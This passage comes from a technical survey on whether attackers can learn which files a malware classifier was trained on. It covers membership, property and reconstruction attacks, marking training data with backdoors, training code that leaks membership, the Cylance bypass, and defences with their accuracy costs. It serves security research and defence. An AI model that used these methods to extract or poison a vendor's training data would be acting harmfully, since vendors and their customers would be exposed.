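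This conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. An attacker who wants to know about a particular file can't choose whether it has drifted. And because only the non-members had drifted, an attack could succeed by recognising drift without detecting membership. Na and colleagues explain that the drifted examples stand out in much the same way as outliers. Their proposed defence, MIAdapt, adds noise to the classifier's outputs so that drifted examples no longer stand out. It reduced the confidence attack on the handwritten digits to 50.2%, about the same as guessing, which is what one would expect if the attack had been detecting drift.

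The results without drift are better evidence about memorization. None of the four attacks averaged more than 53.7% on any dataset. All four averaged 49.8% on the census records, where the classifier has two classes, as a malware classifier does. These averages again come from attacks that don't adjust for individual examples, so they can't rule out that a few records are exposed.

### Comparing an attack with a rule that ignores the model

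One way to test whether an attack detects membership is to compare it with a rule that never queries the model. For the first face classifier, the rule "member if the person is over 20" would always be right. For the digits, an even simpler rule would be to check the background in one corner of each image. With the scaling that researchers normally use for MNIST, a black background pixel is −0.42 in the members and −0.18 in the drifted non-members. This check would identify almost every member, while the confidence attack was right 83% of the time.

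Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, made this kind of comparison before attacking language models. They split each collection of texts into a training part and a held-back part, and checked that classifiers that saw only the text could hardly tell the two apart. In one test, an attack that used the model's outputs then identified 87% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Differences between the two parts couldn't explain this result, so the information must have come from the model.

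To show that a malware classifier leaks anything about which files it was trained on, an attack has to beat a simple rule based on the file's date. If a vendor finished training in June and a file first appeared in September, the file can't have been in the training data, and an attacker who knows both dates doesn't need the classifier. If the file appeared before June, how the classifier treats newer files is irrelevant to whether that file was in the training data.

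Real drift can also make an attack harder, because the attacker may hold a later version than the vendor had. Berrang and colleagues tested this with repeated blood samples from 26 lung cancer patients. When the attacker had a patient's later sample instead of the one in the study, the attack's AUC was 0.56, close to guessing. When the researchers imitated the change with random noise of the same size, the AUC was 0.998. The artificial drift that Na and colleagues used for most of their datasets may also be a poor guide to how programs change between versions.

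EMBER2024 makes it easy to repeat the mistake about dates, because its test files are all newer than its training files. A researcher who treated the training files as members and the test files as non-members could report a successful attack that had only learned to recognise new files. Windows program headers also contain a creation date, which is often accurate, so an attack model given the features might learn the date rule by itself.

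In a fair test, the researcher would set aside random files from each of the 52 weeks of training data, train the classifier on the rest, and use the files set aside as non-members. Both sets would contain variants of the large families, so the researcher would have to report results separately for files with and without close relatives. The results for files without close relatives would show most clearly whether the classifier remembers individual files.

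## Whether attackers have the access these attacks need

LiRA needs the classifier's score for the target file and many similar files to train shadow models. Label-only attacks don't need the score but may need thousands of queries. Attackers can often become customers of a security product, but products vary in how much they show customers.

### Verdicts

Verdicts are easy to get. VirusTotal shows whether each engine flagged a submitted file and what name the engine gave it. VirusTotal shares files, so a criminal group wouldn't want to submit a secret tool there, but it could use a "counter-antivirus" service, which lets criminals check their malware against security products. In May 2025, police in several countries seized four domains that sold such services. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, said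 that investigators had made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware groups. According to The Record, Dutch police called one of the services, AVCheck, among the largest of its kind. These services presumably don't pass files to antivirus vendors, since they would have few customers if they did.

These customers want to know whether a product will catch their malware, and neither account mentions anyone asking what a vendor trained on. A verdict is also poor evidence of what was in the training data. Against the two-class census model, the label-only attack did no better than the gap attack, even with 10,000 queries per record. The names that engines give to malware could in principle reveal more, since models with many classes tend to leak more than models with two. But a name may come from a signature rather than a trained model, and then it would carry no statistical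 trace of the training set.

### Scores

Some products do show scores. Elastic's *Malicious File*, a guide for analysts who use the company's security software, explains that an alert from the machine learning model includes a score from 0 to 1 and the model's version. Cylance, whose antivirus product relied heavily on machine learning, used a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most benign. Customers could read the scores in the program's log file, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019).

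These scores are less useful to an attacker than the ones in most experiments. Elastic describes the score as part of an alert, so someone testing the harmless invoicing program would probably see no alert and no score. For malware, the alert may not show the model's own score. According to an answer in the Elastic forum thread *Getting crazy with nnotes.dll*, some versions of the software report 1.0 for any file that matches a signature, whatever the model calculated. LiRA needs the model's own score, so it wouldn't work on those files. But the alert would also show that a signature had matched, and the criminal group could learn more from that about what the vendor knows than from a membership test.

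A score at the limit of its scale can also hide the effect of training. Cylance's product gave the WannaCry ransomware −1,000, the lowest possible score. If training on one more copy had increased the model's confidence, the log would not have shown it. The hacking tool Mimikatz scored −799, so its score could have moved in either direction.

An attacker who can read scores still has to estimate what the score would have been without the file, and this is harder against a commercial model than against one trained on a public dataset. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the company trained its model on about a billion files and that it looked at 4 million features. EMBER2024's training set has about 2.6 million files, each represented by 2,568 numbers. Shadow models built from EMBER2024 would learn from a collection nearly 400 times smaller than Cylance's. One file probably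 matters more in a smaller collection, so the attacker might expect a bigger shift in the score than the vendor's model would show. The attacker could then wrongly conclude that the file wasn't in the training set.

### Explanations

A counterfactual explanation helps the user understand a classifier's verdict by describing a small change to the input that would have produced a different one. For example, an analyst might learn that a program would have passed if it had imported two fewer functions. The explanation also reveals roughly how far the file lies from the decision boundary. Label-only attacks on images needed about 2,500 queries to estimate such a distance, and a good counterfactual might provide it in one. An attacker would gain less from counterfactuals if the product already showed scores, because scores carry much the same information.

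Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021), in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity*, used counterfactual explanations to attack security classifiers that they could only query. They report that the explanations helped an attacker to infer whether a record was in the training data and to copy a model, among other things. But they tested membership inference on leaked passwords, and used malware data for the other attacks. A nearby counterfactual for a short string like a password is much easier to interpret than one for a program with thousands of features. The results are a reason to test explanations of malware verdicts, but they don't measure how much such explanations reveal about training files.

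Explanations in commercial products can take a different form. Sophos, a security company, offers its customers an analysis that compares a file's attributes, including its imported functions, most significant strings and compiler, with those of millions of known good and bad files. If the analysis were detailed enough to show that a string unique to the invoicing program also occurred among the known good files, that would be strong evidence that Sophos had some version of the program. A general remark that the imports look normal would reveal almost nothing about whether Sophos had it.

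The same report lists how often the company's laboratory has seen the file and when it first did. This comes close to answering the criminal group's question, although a laboratory can see a file without training on it. However, Sophos explains that when a customer requests this information, the product takes the file out of quarantine and submits it to the laboratory. To learn that its tool was unknown, the group would therefore have to give the laboratory a copy.

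### A copy of the model

Many products run at least one model on the customer's own machine, so an attacker can buy the product and take it apart. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber did this with Cylance's product in 2019. Vice reports that they worked out which features the model used and how it weighted them in its score. They also found that Cylance had given special treatment to certain families of legitimate programs, including an online game, to avoid false alarms. This treatment could outweigh clear signs of malware, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit it.

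According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company disputed how serious this was, saying that the technique got past one component of the product in certain circumstances and was not universal. It released a fix within three days of the researchers' announcement. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), describes the special treatment as an uncommon design choice, but adds that the researchers' way of recovering features would probably work on other security products that use machine learning.

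The Cylance case shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a vendor's decisions from a model on their own computer. Ashkenazy and Zini learned which features mattered and which programs the vendor favoured, but they didn't recover any of the billion training files or test whether a particular file was among them. Even a model's full weights don't identify the files it was trained on, because different collections can produce the same model. The favoured families do suggest that Cylance had come across those programs and had trouble with them, and Ashkenazy inferred that games had been causing false alarms. Revealing this about a popular game harms nobody. But if a vendor made a similar exception for one customer's in-house software, an outsider who recognised the software from it could identify the customer without any statistical analysis.

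For membership inference, having the model mainly helps an attacker by letting them test files in private. On a disconnected computer, they can test a secret tool without sending the vendor a copy, make as many queries as they like, and read the score of a harmless file that would never raise an alert. They still need shadow models or another way to estimate how the model would score the file if it hadn't trained on it. They also have access only to the models that the vendor ships, not to those that run in a cloud service such as Microsoft Defender's.

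### Two versions of the same model

Malware classifiers need regular updates, and each update gives an attacker another model to compare. Elastic releases new models about once a month. Cylance retrained its model about every six months, and customers could keep the old version. An attacker could therefore easily have two versions at the same time.

An average shows why this is useful. Suppose a vendor announces that the 1,000 files in its collection average 500 kilobytes, then adds 10 files and announces a new average of 510 kilobytes. An attacker can learn little about any one file from either average alone, but can use both to calculate the average size of just the 10 new files: (1,010 × 510 − 1,000 × 500)/10, or 1,510 kilobytes.

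*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to classifiers. Its attack compares the loss on an example before and after an update, using either the difference or the ratio. If the invoicing program's score falls from 0.047 to 0.0067, its loss falls from 0.049 to 0.0067. The ratio is 0.14, which suggests that the vendor added the program to the training data. If a common Windows utility's score falls from 0.0025 to 0.0020, the ratio is 0.8, which is very little evidence that the utility was added. The old model takes the place of the "without" curve in LiRA, because it certainly didn't train on the new files.

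The biggest improvement came on small photographs of clothing. When the update added only 10 images to a model trained on 1,000, the best attack was right 79% of the time with access to both versions and 52% with access to the new version alone. With 320 new images, its accuracy fell to 70%. In these tests the attacker set the threshold using a batch that contained known numbers of new and unused images. Jagielski and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption. The next table gives results for a more realistic attacker, who uses the ratio of losses and sets the threshold with one shadow model. The single-version figures show the better result from the gap attack and a loss threshold.

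| Data | Classes | New examples | Update on new data only: one version | Update on new data only: both versions | Update on all data: one version | Update on all data: both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs | 10 | 10 | 53% | 72% | 52% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 53% | 68% | 59% | 63% |
| Shopping records | 100 | 250 | 51% | 58% | 51% | 54% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 10 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% |

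The film review classifier is the closest to a malware classifier because it also has two classes (positive and negative). Having both versions of the model raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 60% when the update used only the new reviews. When the update used all the data, the improvement to 55% was not statistically significant.

Attackers can more easily tell which files were added in an update when those files differ from the old ones. In another test, Jagielski and colleagues trained a model to tell animals from vehicles using 5,000 pictures of cats and aeroplanes, then updated it with 50 more pictures. The attack was right 56% of the time when a fifth of the new pictures showed birds or cars, and 69% of the time when all of them did. Unlike Na and colleagues, they drew the non-members from the same mixture as the new members, so the attack couldn't succeed just by recognising birds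 and cars. The model had to change a lot to handle the new kinds of picture, and it fitted the particular examples it was given. A vendor's first samples of a new malware family might be exposed in the same way.

With a stricter threshold, the same attack found 19% of the new pictures with 94% precision on a balanced set, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, precision would drop to about 14%.

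An attacker with several versions of a model can also infer when a file was added to the training data, which Jagielski and colleagues call entry inference. Over eight updates to a CIFAR-10 model, their attack matched an image to the update that added it 38% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. If a product is updated monthly, a criminal group might learn roughly when the vendor got the group's tool, and so which of its break-ins probably exposed it.

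These results are limited because every experiment continued training from the previous version, so most of what changed between versions came from the new data. When a vendor retrains from scratch, the scores of files it has had for years change too. In the earlier LiRA example, the invoicing program's converted value had a standard deviation of 1 between training runs. The difference between two separate runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the shift of 2 caused by adding the program would be harder to see than in LiRA, which compares a single score with a known average. The size of the update also matters, and a vendor with hundreds of millions of training files may add far more than 250 in a month.

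Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an older version of a model doesn't help an attacker who gets only a yes-or-no guess about membership from each version. The best strategy is to rely on the new version's guess and ignore the old one's. The gap attack gives this kind of guess, so the result covers an attacker who sees only verdicts.

But the proof concerns accuracy on a balanced set, and an old verdict can still help an attacker tell which guesses are more reliable. Suppose a product flagged the invoicing program in May and passed it in June. If a model trained on the program would pass it 95% of the time, and one not trained on it 30% of the time, the changed verdict multiplies the odds of membership by about three. An attacker who started from even odds would be 76% sure. Two clean verdicts in a row would barely change the odds. Even a changed verdict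 is ambiguous, because the vendor may have put the program on an allowlist without training on it.

### Marked files

Someone who can influence the training data can prepare a better test in advance. Vendors need a constant supply of new files, and outsiders provide many of them. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues write in *Being Single Has Benefits* (2020) that security companies retrain their detectors with files from public sources such as VirusTotal. The conference talk *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019) makes the same point about commercial feeds built largely from user-submitted files.

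Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference via Backdooring*, proposed that data owners mark their data so they can check whether anyone has trained on it without permission. Suppose the company that wrote the invoicing program wants to know whether its antivirus vendor trains on uploaded files. It designs 1,000 harmless marks, picks one at random, and adds it to many of its programs before the vendor collects them. After the next update, it makes a new set of programs, runs the classifier on copies with each of the 1,000 marks, and compares the marks' average scores. If the vendor never trained on the marked files, the chosen mark has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the most extreme average, so the test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The company doesn't need shadow models or any knowledge of the vendor's other files.

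The test works only if the classifier learns to associate the mark with a label. This is easiest when the label is wrong, because the mark is then the only thing that explains it. The Macquarie University thesis *Membership Inference Via Backdooring In Image-Based Malware Classification* took this approach, putting marked images of malware in the benign class. The intended users were malware developers who might want to know whether a vendor had trained on their code. The test needs only a few queries and no control over the network's design.

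An outsider would struggle to repeat this against a vendor. A vendor chooses its own labels, and one that followed Joyce and colleagues' rule would discard or correct any sample that several engines flagged. The test also requires probabilities, which many products don't show. Marking 1% of the training data, as in the thesis, would take 2 million files in a collection of 200 million. Shapira and colleagues' attack plants files to make a classifier miss one piece of malware. They estimated that complete success would take a few million uploads, and considered this a serious limit on anyone uploading the files directly.

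Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Plain Sight*, removed one of these obstacles with a marking method that keeps each example's natural label. They designed it for auditing unauthorised use of data. It suits a company that wants to check on its vendor better, because any of the company's programs that entered the training set would be labelled benign whatever the company did. It is less clear whether enough of them would enter the training set for a classifier to learn the mark.

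A positive result would show that the vendor had trained on marked files, and so that it uses files from wherever the company had placed them. Unlike ordinary membership inference, it wouldn't identify which marked files the vendor used or reveal anything about files submitted before the marking began.

### Training code from a malicious supplier

An attacker might influence the training program instead of the data. Yeom and colleagues described a program that leaks its training set to anyone with a secret key, and Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) later built a practical version for neural networks in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*. Their attacker supplies training code to an organisation, never sees the data or the training process, and can only query the finished model.

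For each training example, the malicious code creates a secret artificial one and makes the network memorise it. To test a candidate later, the attacker computes the matching artificial example and submits it. A very low loss means the candidate was in the training set. Chen and Pattabiraman's first attempt found 52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, because the network had trouble learning two very different kinds of input at once. After they changed the design to address this, the attack found over 99% of members on average at the same false-positive rate, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. They tested the attack, which needed no shadow models, on five datasets and 13 network designs.

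The leak is also hard to notice. In a CIFAR-10 example, the compromised and uncompromised models had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. A standard membership attack found about 12% to 13% of members in both, while the attacker found all of them in the compromised model. A vendor that tested its classifier with LiRA before release would see nothing unusual, because LiRA submits the real files and the leak is in the model's outputs for artificial ones.

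Chen and Pattabiraman aimed the attack at organisations without machine learning experts, and cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted using outside code without reading it. Antivirus vendors employ people who would be more likely to read it, but they also build on public software, just as the baseline models for both EMBER datasets use LightGBM. The attack has been shown on neural networks, but not on boosted trees. It also requires the attacker to submit artificial inputs and measure the loss. Against an antivirus product, the attacker would have to turn each input into a file that the product accepts, and then read its score.

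## Whether attackers can learn about the whole collection or rebuild files

Attackers use property inference to try to learn the make-up of a whole collection, which would tell a rival vendor more than whether the collection contains one particular file. They use reconstruction to try to recover the contents of a file, such as the invoicing program, which would be more useful to someone after a company's secrets.

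### Telling two collections apart

Suppose the rival wants to know whether a vendor's collection includes programs from a particular toolchain, like the one Canale left out. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, set out the usual method, which has four steps:

1. Choose two possibilities, for example that a tenth of the vendor's benign files come from the toolchain, or that none do.
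2. Put together a training set that matches each possibility.
3. Train many shadow models on each set, using the same design as the vendor's model.
4. Train a second model, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups of shadow models apart by their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Then run it on the vendor's model.

Omitting a whole group of files from the training data leaves a much clearer trace than omitting one file, as with the ransomware family of 2,000 variants. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) uses the term "property existence" for attacks that test whether a property is present in the data at all. A criminal group trying to find out whether a vendor has any samples of its malware family would be running this kind of test.

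The attacker doesn't always need the parameters. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker sends the same queries to every shadow model, joins each model's outputs into one row, and trains the meta-classifier on those rows. A product that shows scores for every file would allow this. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) extends the attack from two possible answers to several, which would suit a rival trying to estimate a proportion.

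Training the shadow models takes a lot of computation. According to *On the Risks of Distribution Inference*, attackers using the leading method train hundreds or thousands of them. At the speed Anderson and Roth reported, training 1,000 sets of boosted trees would take one laptop 125 days. A rival vendor could easily spread that work over many machines. In the attack from Northeastern University's *SNAP*, the attacker instead plants some of the training data and then queries the finished model. Against a malware vendor, this attack would face the same obstacles as the marked files described earlier.

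### Two experiments on security classifiers

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) introduced the idea in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, thinking of trade secrets rather than privacy. One of their targets was a support vector machine that sorted records of network connections into web traffic and DNS traffic (lookups that translate domain names into addresses). This kind of model separates two classes with a boundary and stores the training examples closest to it, known as support vectors. The researchers trained 70 such classifiers, half on data in which all the web traffic went to Google's search engine and half on data in which none of it did. A decision tree then predicted which group each support vector came from. It found 93% of the vectors from the Google group, with a precision of 95%.

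These figures count individual support vectors (5,291 in total), not whole classifiers. The researchers also seem to have split the data between training and testing by vector rather than by classifier, so the decision tree may have been tested on vectors from classifiers it had trained on. Telling "all Google" from "no Google" is also much easier than telling 10% from 12%. Ateniese and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to sell classifiers trained on such lopsided data. They wanted to test commercial products but couldn't get legal permission.

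Support vector machines are also a special case, because they store the complete feature rows of some training files. A vendor that shipped one to its customers would give them those rows. Boosted trees and neural networks don't store rows this way.

*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the attack to neural networks. The units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so two equivalent networks can look quite different to a meta-classifier. To solve this, Ganju and colleagues treated each layer as an unordered set. One of their targets detected Bitcoin mining from performance counters, which record events inside a computer's processor. They found that the detector leaked whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre,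 two processor flaws that became public in 2018.

Knowing that a patch is missing would be useful to an intruder, but neither experiment used file contents. Ateniese and colleagues used connection records, and Ganju and colleagues used measurements of running machines. A processor patch can also affect measurements throughout a machine's logs, whereas one toolchain or malware family makes up only part of a vendor's collection.

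How much a leaked property matters also depends on whom it describes. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that property inference is a minor privacy risk because it reveals facts about a collection and not a person. It makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, because one device's data may all concern its owner. Domingo-Ferrer also co-wrote the sceptical review with five conditions, so the two papers aren't independent. The distinction is still useful for malware. If a company trains a detector only on files from its own machines, any property of the training data is a fact about that company. A global vendor's collection mixes files from many customers, so its properties mostly concern the vendor, which may still want to keep them secret.

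De Cristofaro doubts that it is possible, or even desirable, to hide the general characteristics of a class in a good classifier. An attacker can already learn which malware families a product detects by scanning a few samples with it. The attacker would learn more from property inference when the property has little to do with the verdict, such as the share of benign files that came from hospitals.

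### Attempts to hide a property

Stock and colleagues tried to remove a property from a trained neural network. Their method, property unlearning, adjusts the network until a particular meta-classifier can no longer infer the property. It worked well against that meta-classifier, with little loss of accuracy, but didn't protect against others built to detect the same property. The researchers examined several meta-classifiers and found that each relied on different parts of the target network. They suspect that no adjustment after training can remove a property completely without badly damaging the model.

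Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, takes a different approach. After ordinary training, the owner continues training on data from the other possible distribution, with a penalty if the model's error rates differ between groups. The paper states a limit on the attacker's advantage:

advantage ≤ Δ × W

Here Δ is the largest difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer among examples with the same correct label. W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the mix of groups differs between the two possible training sets. Suppose a malware classifier flags 4% of benign programs from one toolchain and 1% of those from another, and detects malware from both equally well. Then Δ is 0.03, and if W is 0.5, the advantage is at most 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

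The proof covers less than this suggests, because it treats the advantage as the difference between how often one model gives positive answers on two populations. Exact scores and parameters can still differ when error rates are equal, so an attacker who studies them has more to work with. In tests on census income records, the accuracy gap that the attacker exploits fell from about 15% to under 4%. Similar tests used other records about people, photographs of faces and written biographies, but none used malware. For Canale's MalConv, the same defence would mean training on programs from the missing toolchain. That should also reduce the false alarms, but largely because it would fill the gap in the collection.

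### A typical example is not a training file

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define data reconstruction as recovering a model's training set, which is harder than membership inference because the attacker must also find the examples. They found that researchers had not agreed on a definition or on how to measure success. Of the ten attacks they reviewed, all on image models, eight need access to the model's internals. Another needs a collection of similar images. The last, Updates-Leak, compares a model's outputs before and after an update to try to rebuild the examples the owner added. It is the closest match to an attack on a malware-detection product with monthly updates, but it needs data from the same distribution as the vendor's.

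The best-known early result is a recognisable picture of a face. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, recount how Fredrikson and colleagues produced it using only a person's name and access to a face recognition service. This technique, model inversion, starts from some initial input x and keeps changing it to make the following sum smaller:

L(f(x), y) + λR(x)

The first term, L, is small when the model f confidently assigns x to the chosen class y. The second, R, penalises implausible inputs, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Nothing in the formula refers to a training example. The face was recognisable because each class in that model was one person, so a typical member of the class looked like that person. A malware classifier puts thousands of families in one class, so the same search could produce a composite that matches no real file.

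Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *Model Inversion Attacks* that a plain search on deep networks tends to produce meaningless inputs that still score highly. Later attacks therefore use a generative model, trained on similar public data, to keep the results realistic. This makes the output harder to interpret, because a convincing detail may come from the generative model rather than the target. If someone attacked a malware classifier with a model that generates programs, the result might contain a plausible server address that no vendor had collected.

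Real training examples can sometimes be recovered, though. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* with small two-class networks, such as one that told animals from vehicles. They relied on a mathematical result that applies to certain networks when training continues long after they classify every training example correctly. The parameters of such a network approach a weighted sum with one term for each training example. The attacker searches for images and weights that would make this sum match the network's parameters. Many of the recovered images were clearly recognisable as particular training images.

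These networks had only 500 training images each, and the animal and vehicle network classified only 77.6% of new images correctly. Haim and colleagues suggest that the attack is possible because a network often has more parameters than its training data has unknown values. With EMBER2024's 2,568 features as input, their design would have about 3.6 million parameters. The training set has 2.6 million files, or about 6.7 billion unknown values. By this rough count, the parameters could determine the features of at most about 1,400 files.

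Only the rows closest to the decision boundary are recoverable, because only they have weights above zero in the weighted sum. For a malware classifier, these would include harmless programs that look suspicious, such as ones the product had once flagged by mistake. Because they aren't a random selection, they would be a poor guide to the rest of the collection. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) similarly says that text extracted from language models is usually too biased a sample to reveal the proportions of the training data.

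### From features back to the original

An attacker who recovered all of a file's features would still have to rebuild the file from them. *Sharing FANCI Features* (Holmes, Drichel and Meyer, 2021) studied the same problem with domain names. Some malware generates long lists of random-looking domain names and tries them until one leads to its operator's server. A detector called FANCI sorts the names from failed lookups into those generated by malware and harmless ones, such as typing errors. The harmless names can be sensitive because they may reveal what software a network uses or which sites people visit.

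FANCI reduces each name to 45 numbers, some of which reveal more in combination than separately. For example, if the main part of a name has 8 different characters and a character diversity of 0.8, its length must be 8 / 0.8 = 10. If the digit ratio is 0.2, two of those ten characters are digits, but the features don't show which digits or where they appear. Holmes and colleagues calculated that, on average, about 10^337 possible names share each row of features.

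Most of those names are gibberish, so the researchers trained a neural network to guess realistic ones, using about 362,000 harmless names from each of three university networks. Even when tested on the same collection it had learned from, the model got about half of the characters wrong. On names from the other universities, it got 61% to 75% wrong. The best tenth of these guesses had about 28% of characters wrong, but around half of them were reverse lookups, which are numerical addresses written as names in a standard format. Most of the rest concerned spam filters and similar services. The model did best on names with a predictable structure, which Holmes and colleagues didn't consider sensitive.

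Programs are much longer than domain names, but EMBER's features are also far more detailed. The byte histogram and file size give the exact number of times each byte value occurs. Anderson and Roth's example file has 33,334 bytes. If each byte carries about 6 bits of information, the bytes can be arranged in roughly 10^60,000 ways without changing the histogram. The other features and the rules of the file format exclude most of these arrangements, but leave far too many to identify the original.

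Individual facts are easier to recover than whole files. Anyone can calculate which of EMBER's 1,024 slots a known function name belongs to. With a list of 20,000 function names, an attacker would have about 20 candidates for each occupied slot and could guess among them based on which functions are likely to occur together. This would work for standard Windows functions but not for those in a company's own library, because their names wouldn't be on the list. The row also contains the file's size and some details of its signing certificate. EMBER2024 publishes its rows, so an attacker can try this on the files in that dataset without attacking a model.

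A commercial vendor doesn't publish its training rows, and boosted trees reveal little about them. The thresholds in the trees depend on the training data, so someone with the model can learn roughly how each feature varied across the collection. The thresholds don't show which values belonged to the same file.

### What a raw-byte model could give back

A network that reads raw bytes processes the text that feature extraction throws away, but at each training step MalConv adjusts only to the stretches that gave its filters their strongest responses. With 128 filters and 500-byte windows, these cover at most 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of a two-million-byte program. An internal server address anywhere else would have no direct effect on the filters at that step. Later steps may choose different stretches, so this limits what the network retains but doesn't guarantee that it never uses the address.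 Unlike a generative language model, which can repeat its training data because it produces text, a malware classifier can't write the address out because it produces only a score.

The attacker could instead guess the missing text and test each guess with a membership attack. Domingo-Ferrer points out that trying every possibility for an item with 64 or more bits of information is as hard as guessing a random cryptographic key of that length, which is infeasible. That rules out rebuilding a whole program in this way, but a short secret may have far fewer possibilities. Suppose a competitor has the invoicing program with only the server address removed, and knows that the address begins with 10, as many internal ones do. That leaves about 16.8 million possible addresses. A membership attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 16,800 of them, and might miss the right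 one. In practice the attack would probably do worse, because the candidate files differ by only a few bytes and a classifier would give nearly all of them the same score.

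## Whether the defences are worth their cost

A vendor can make its classifier reveal less by changing what the product shows, where the model runs, how it trains or which files it trains on. Any of these changes can make the classifier less accurate, and small losses of accuracy matter more in malware detection than in classifying photographs. On a test set that is half malware and half benign files, a drop of one percentage point could mean flagging two more of every hundred benign files. A product that used to raise one false alarm per thousand benign files would then raise 21 times as many. Researchers have rarely tested these defences on malware classifiers, so most estimates of the lost accuracy come from other kinds of data.

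### Showing customers less

The defence with the smallest drawback is to hide the classifier's score and show only its verdict. The verdicts stay the same, so the product detects as much malware as before and raises no more false alarms, though analysts lose a guide to which alerts to examine first. Hiding scores works against an attacker who can only send queries, but not against one who can read the model on their own computer.

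Coarser rounding hides more from an attacker but makes the scores less precise. In the earlier LiRA example, the invoicing program scored 0.047 on average in models trained without it and 0.0067 in models trained with it, and the vendor's classifier gave 0.0041. Rounded to two decimal places, these become 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00, so most of the difference is still visible. Rounded to one decimal place, all three become 0.0 and the difference is lost.

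A vendor can also add noise to the model's outputs. Liao and colleagues' CodeBERT model computed its verdict before adding random noise to the logits and loss it showed. At the strongest setting, the attack's AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.62. MemGuard, an older defence whose noise is designed to mislead an attack model, reduced it only to 0.78. But the attack's near-perfect AUC without a defence was hard to believe, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about the noise. If the product draws fresh noise for every query, that attacker can submit one file repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces a noise standard deviation of 10 to 0.1. The vendor could prevent this by returning the same noisy answer each time a file is submitted.

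On CIFAR-10, hiding confidence scores worked less well than it first appeared. Aerni and colleagues tested a defence called HAMP, which randomises the scores but keeps the order of the classes. The LiRA attack identified only 2.1% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack that used only the predicted labels of 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image identified almost three times as many. Programs have no natural equivalent of those copies, so hiding scores may protect malware classifiers better than image classifiers, but that needs testing.

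### Keeping the model off customers' machines

If the model runs only on the vendor's servers, an attacker can't test a secret tool without sending the vendor the file or its features, and the vendor can limit queries. The benefit of also hiding the model's internal numbers is less clear. Against one of the defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, an attack that read the network's internal layers found three times as many members as standard LiRA. That network had an unusual training method, though, and they note that nobody knows whether internal access strengthens attacks on ordinary classifiers.

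Keeping a model in the cloud would weaken protection offline, because a disconnected laptop would miss any malware that only the cloud model detects. Customers might also have to upload more files. A vendor could reduce both problems by shipping a model trained only on public files and keeping the one trained on customers' files in the cloud. The laptop could send the cloud model a program's features instead of the program itself.

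### Training the model to memorise less

Regularisation covers many ways of limiting how closely a model fits its training data. For boosted trees, a vendor might use fewer trees or require more files in each leaf. Because regularisation changes the model itself, it can help against attackers with any kind of access. Jebreel and Sánchez found that such precautions greatly reduced average leakage but lowered accuracy on shopping records by 1.7 points.

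A defence can work well on average and still leave some files exposed. Aerni and colleagues checked for this with canaries, examples chosen to resemble the most exposed ones in a collection. They tested five defences on CIFAR-10, all tuned to at least 88% accuracy, and measured how many canaries an attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | How it works | Most exposed images tested | Members found |
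|---|---|---|---|
| RelaxLoss | Raises the training loss again whenever it falls below a target | Wrongly labelled | About 30% to 70% |
| HAMP | Trains for less confident answers and randomises the confidence shown | Wrongly labelled | About 30% to 70% |
| SELENA | Trains several models on parts of the data, then a final model on their answers to images they hadn't trained on | Wrongly labelled, with a near-duplicate | 52.7% |
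| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model on synthetic images made with the help of a first model | Wrongly labelled | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns features without labels, then trains a simple classifier on them | From a different source | Up to 65%, with internal access |

These rates were from two to more than 50 times as high as those for random images. Data-free distillation had looked like one of the most private defences on average, and its final model never trained on a real image. Mislabelled images resemble a malware vendor's hardest cases, such as harmless programs that look malicious, so the same defences might fail to protect those too.

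### Removing near-duplicates

A vendor can train on only one file from each group of close variants. This should make it harder to detect that a malware family or a company's software was in the training set, because fewer files affect the model in the same way. The defence applies whatever kind of access the attacker has, but the remaining file may be easier to identify once its variants are removed.

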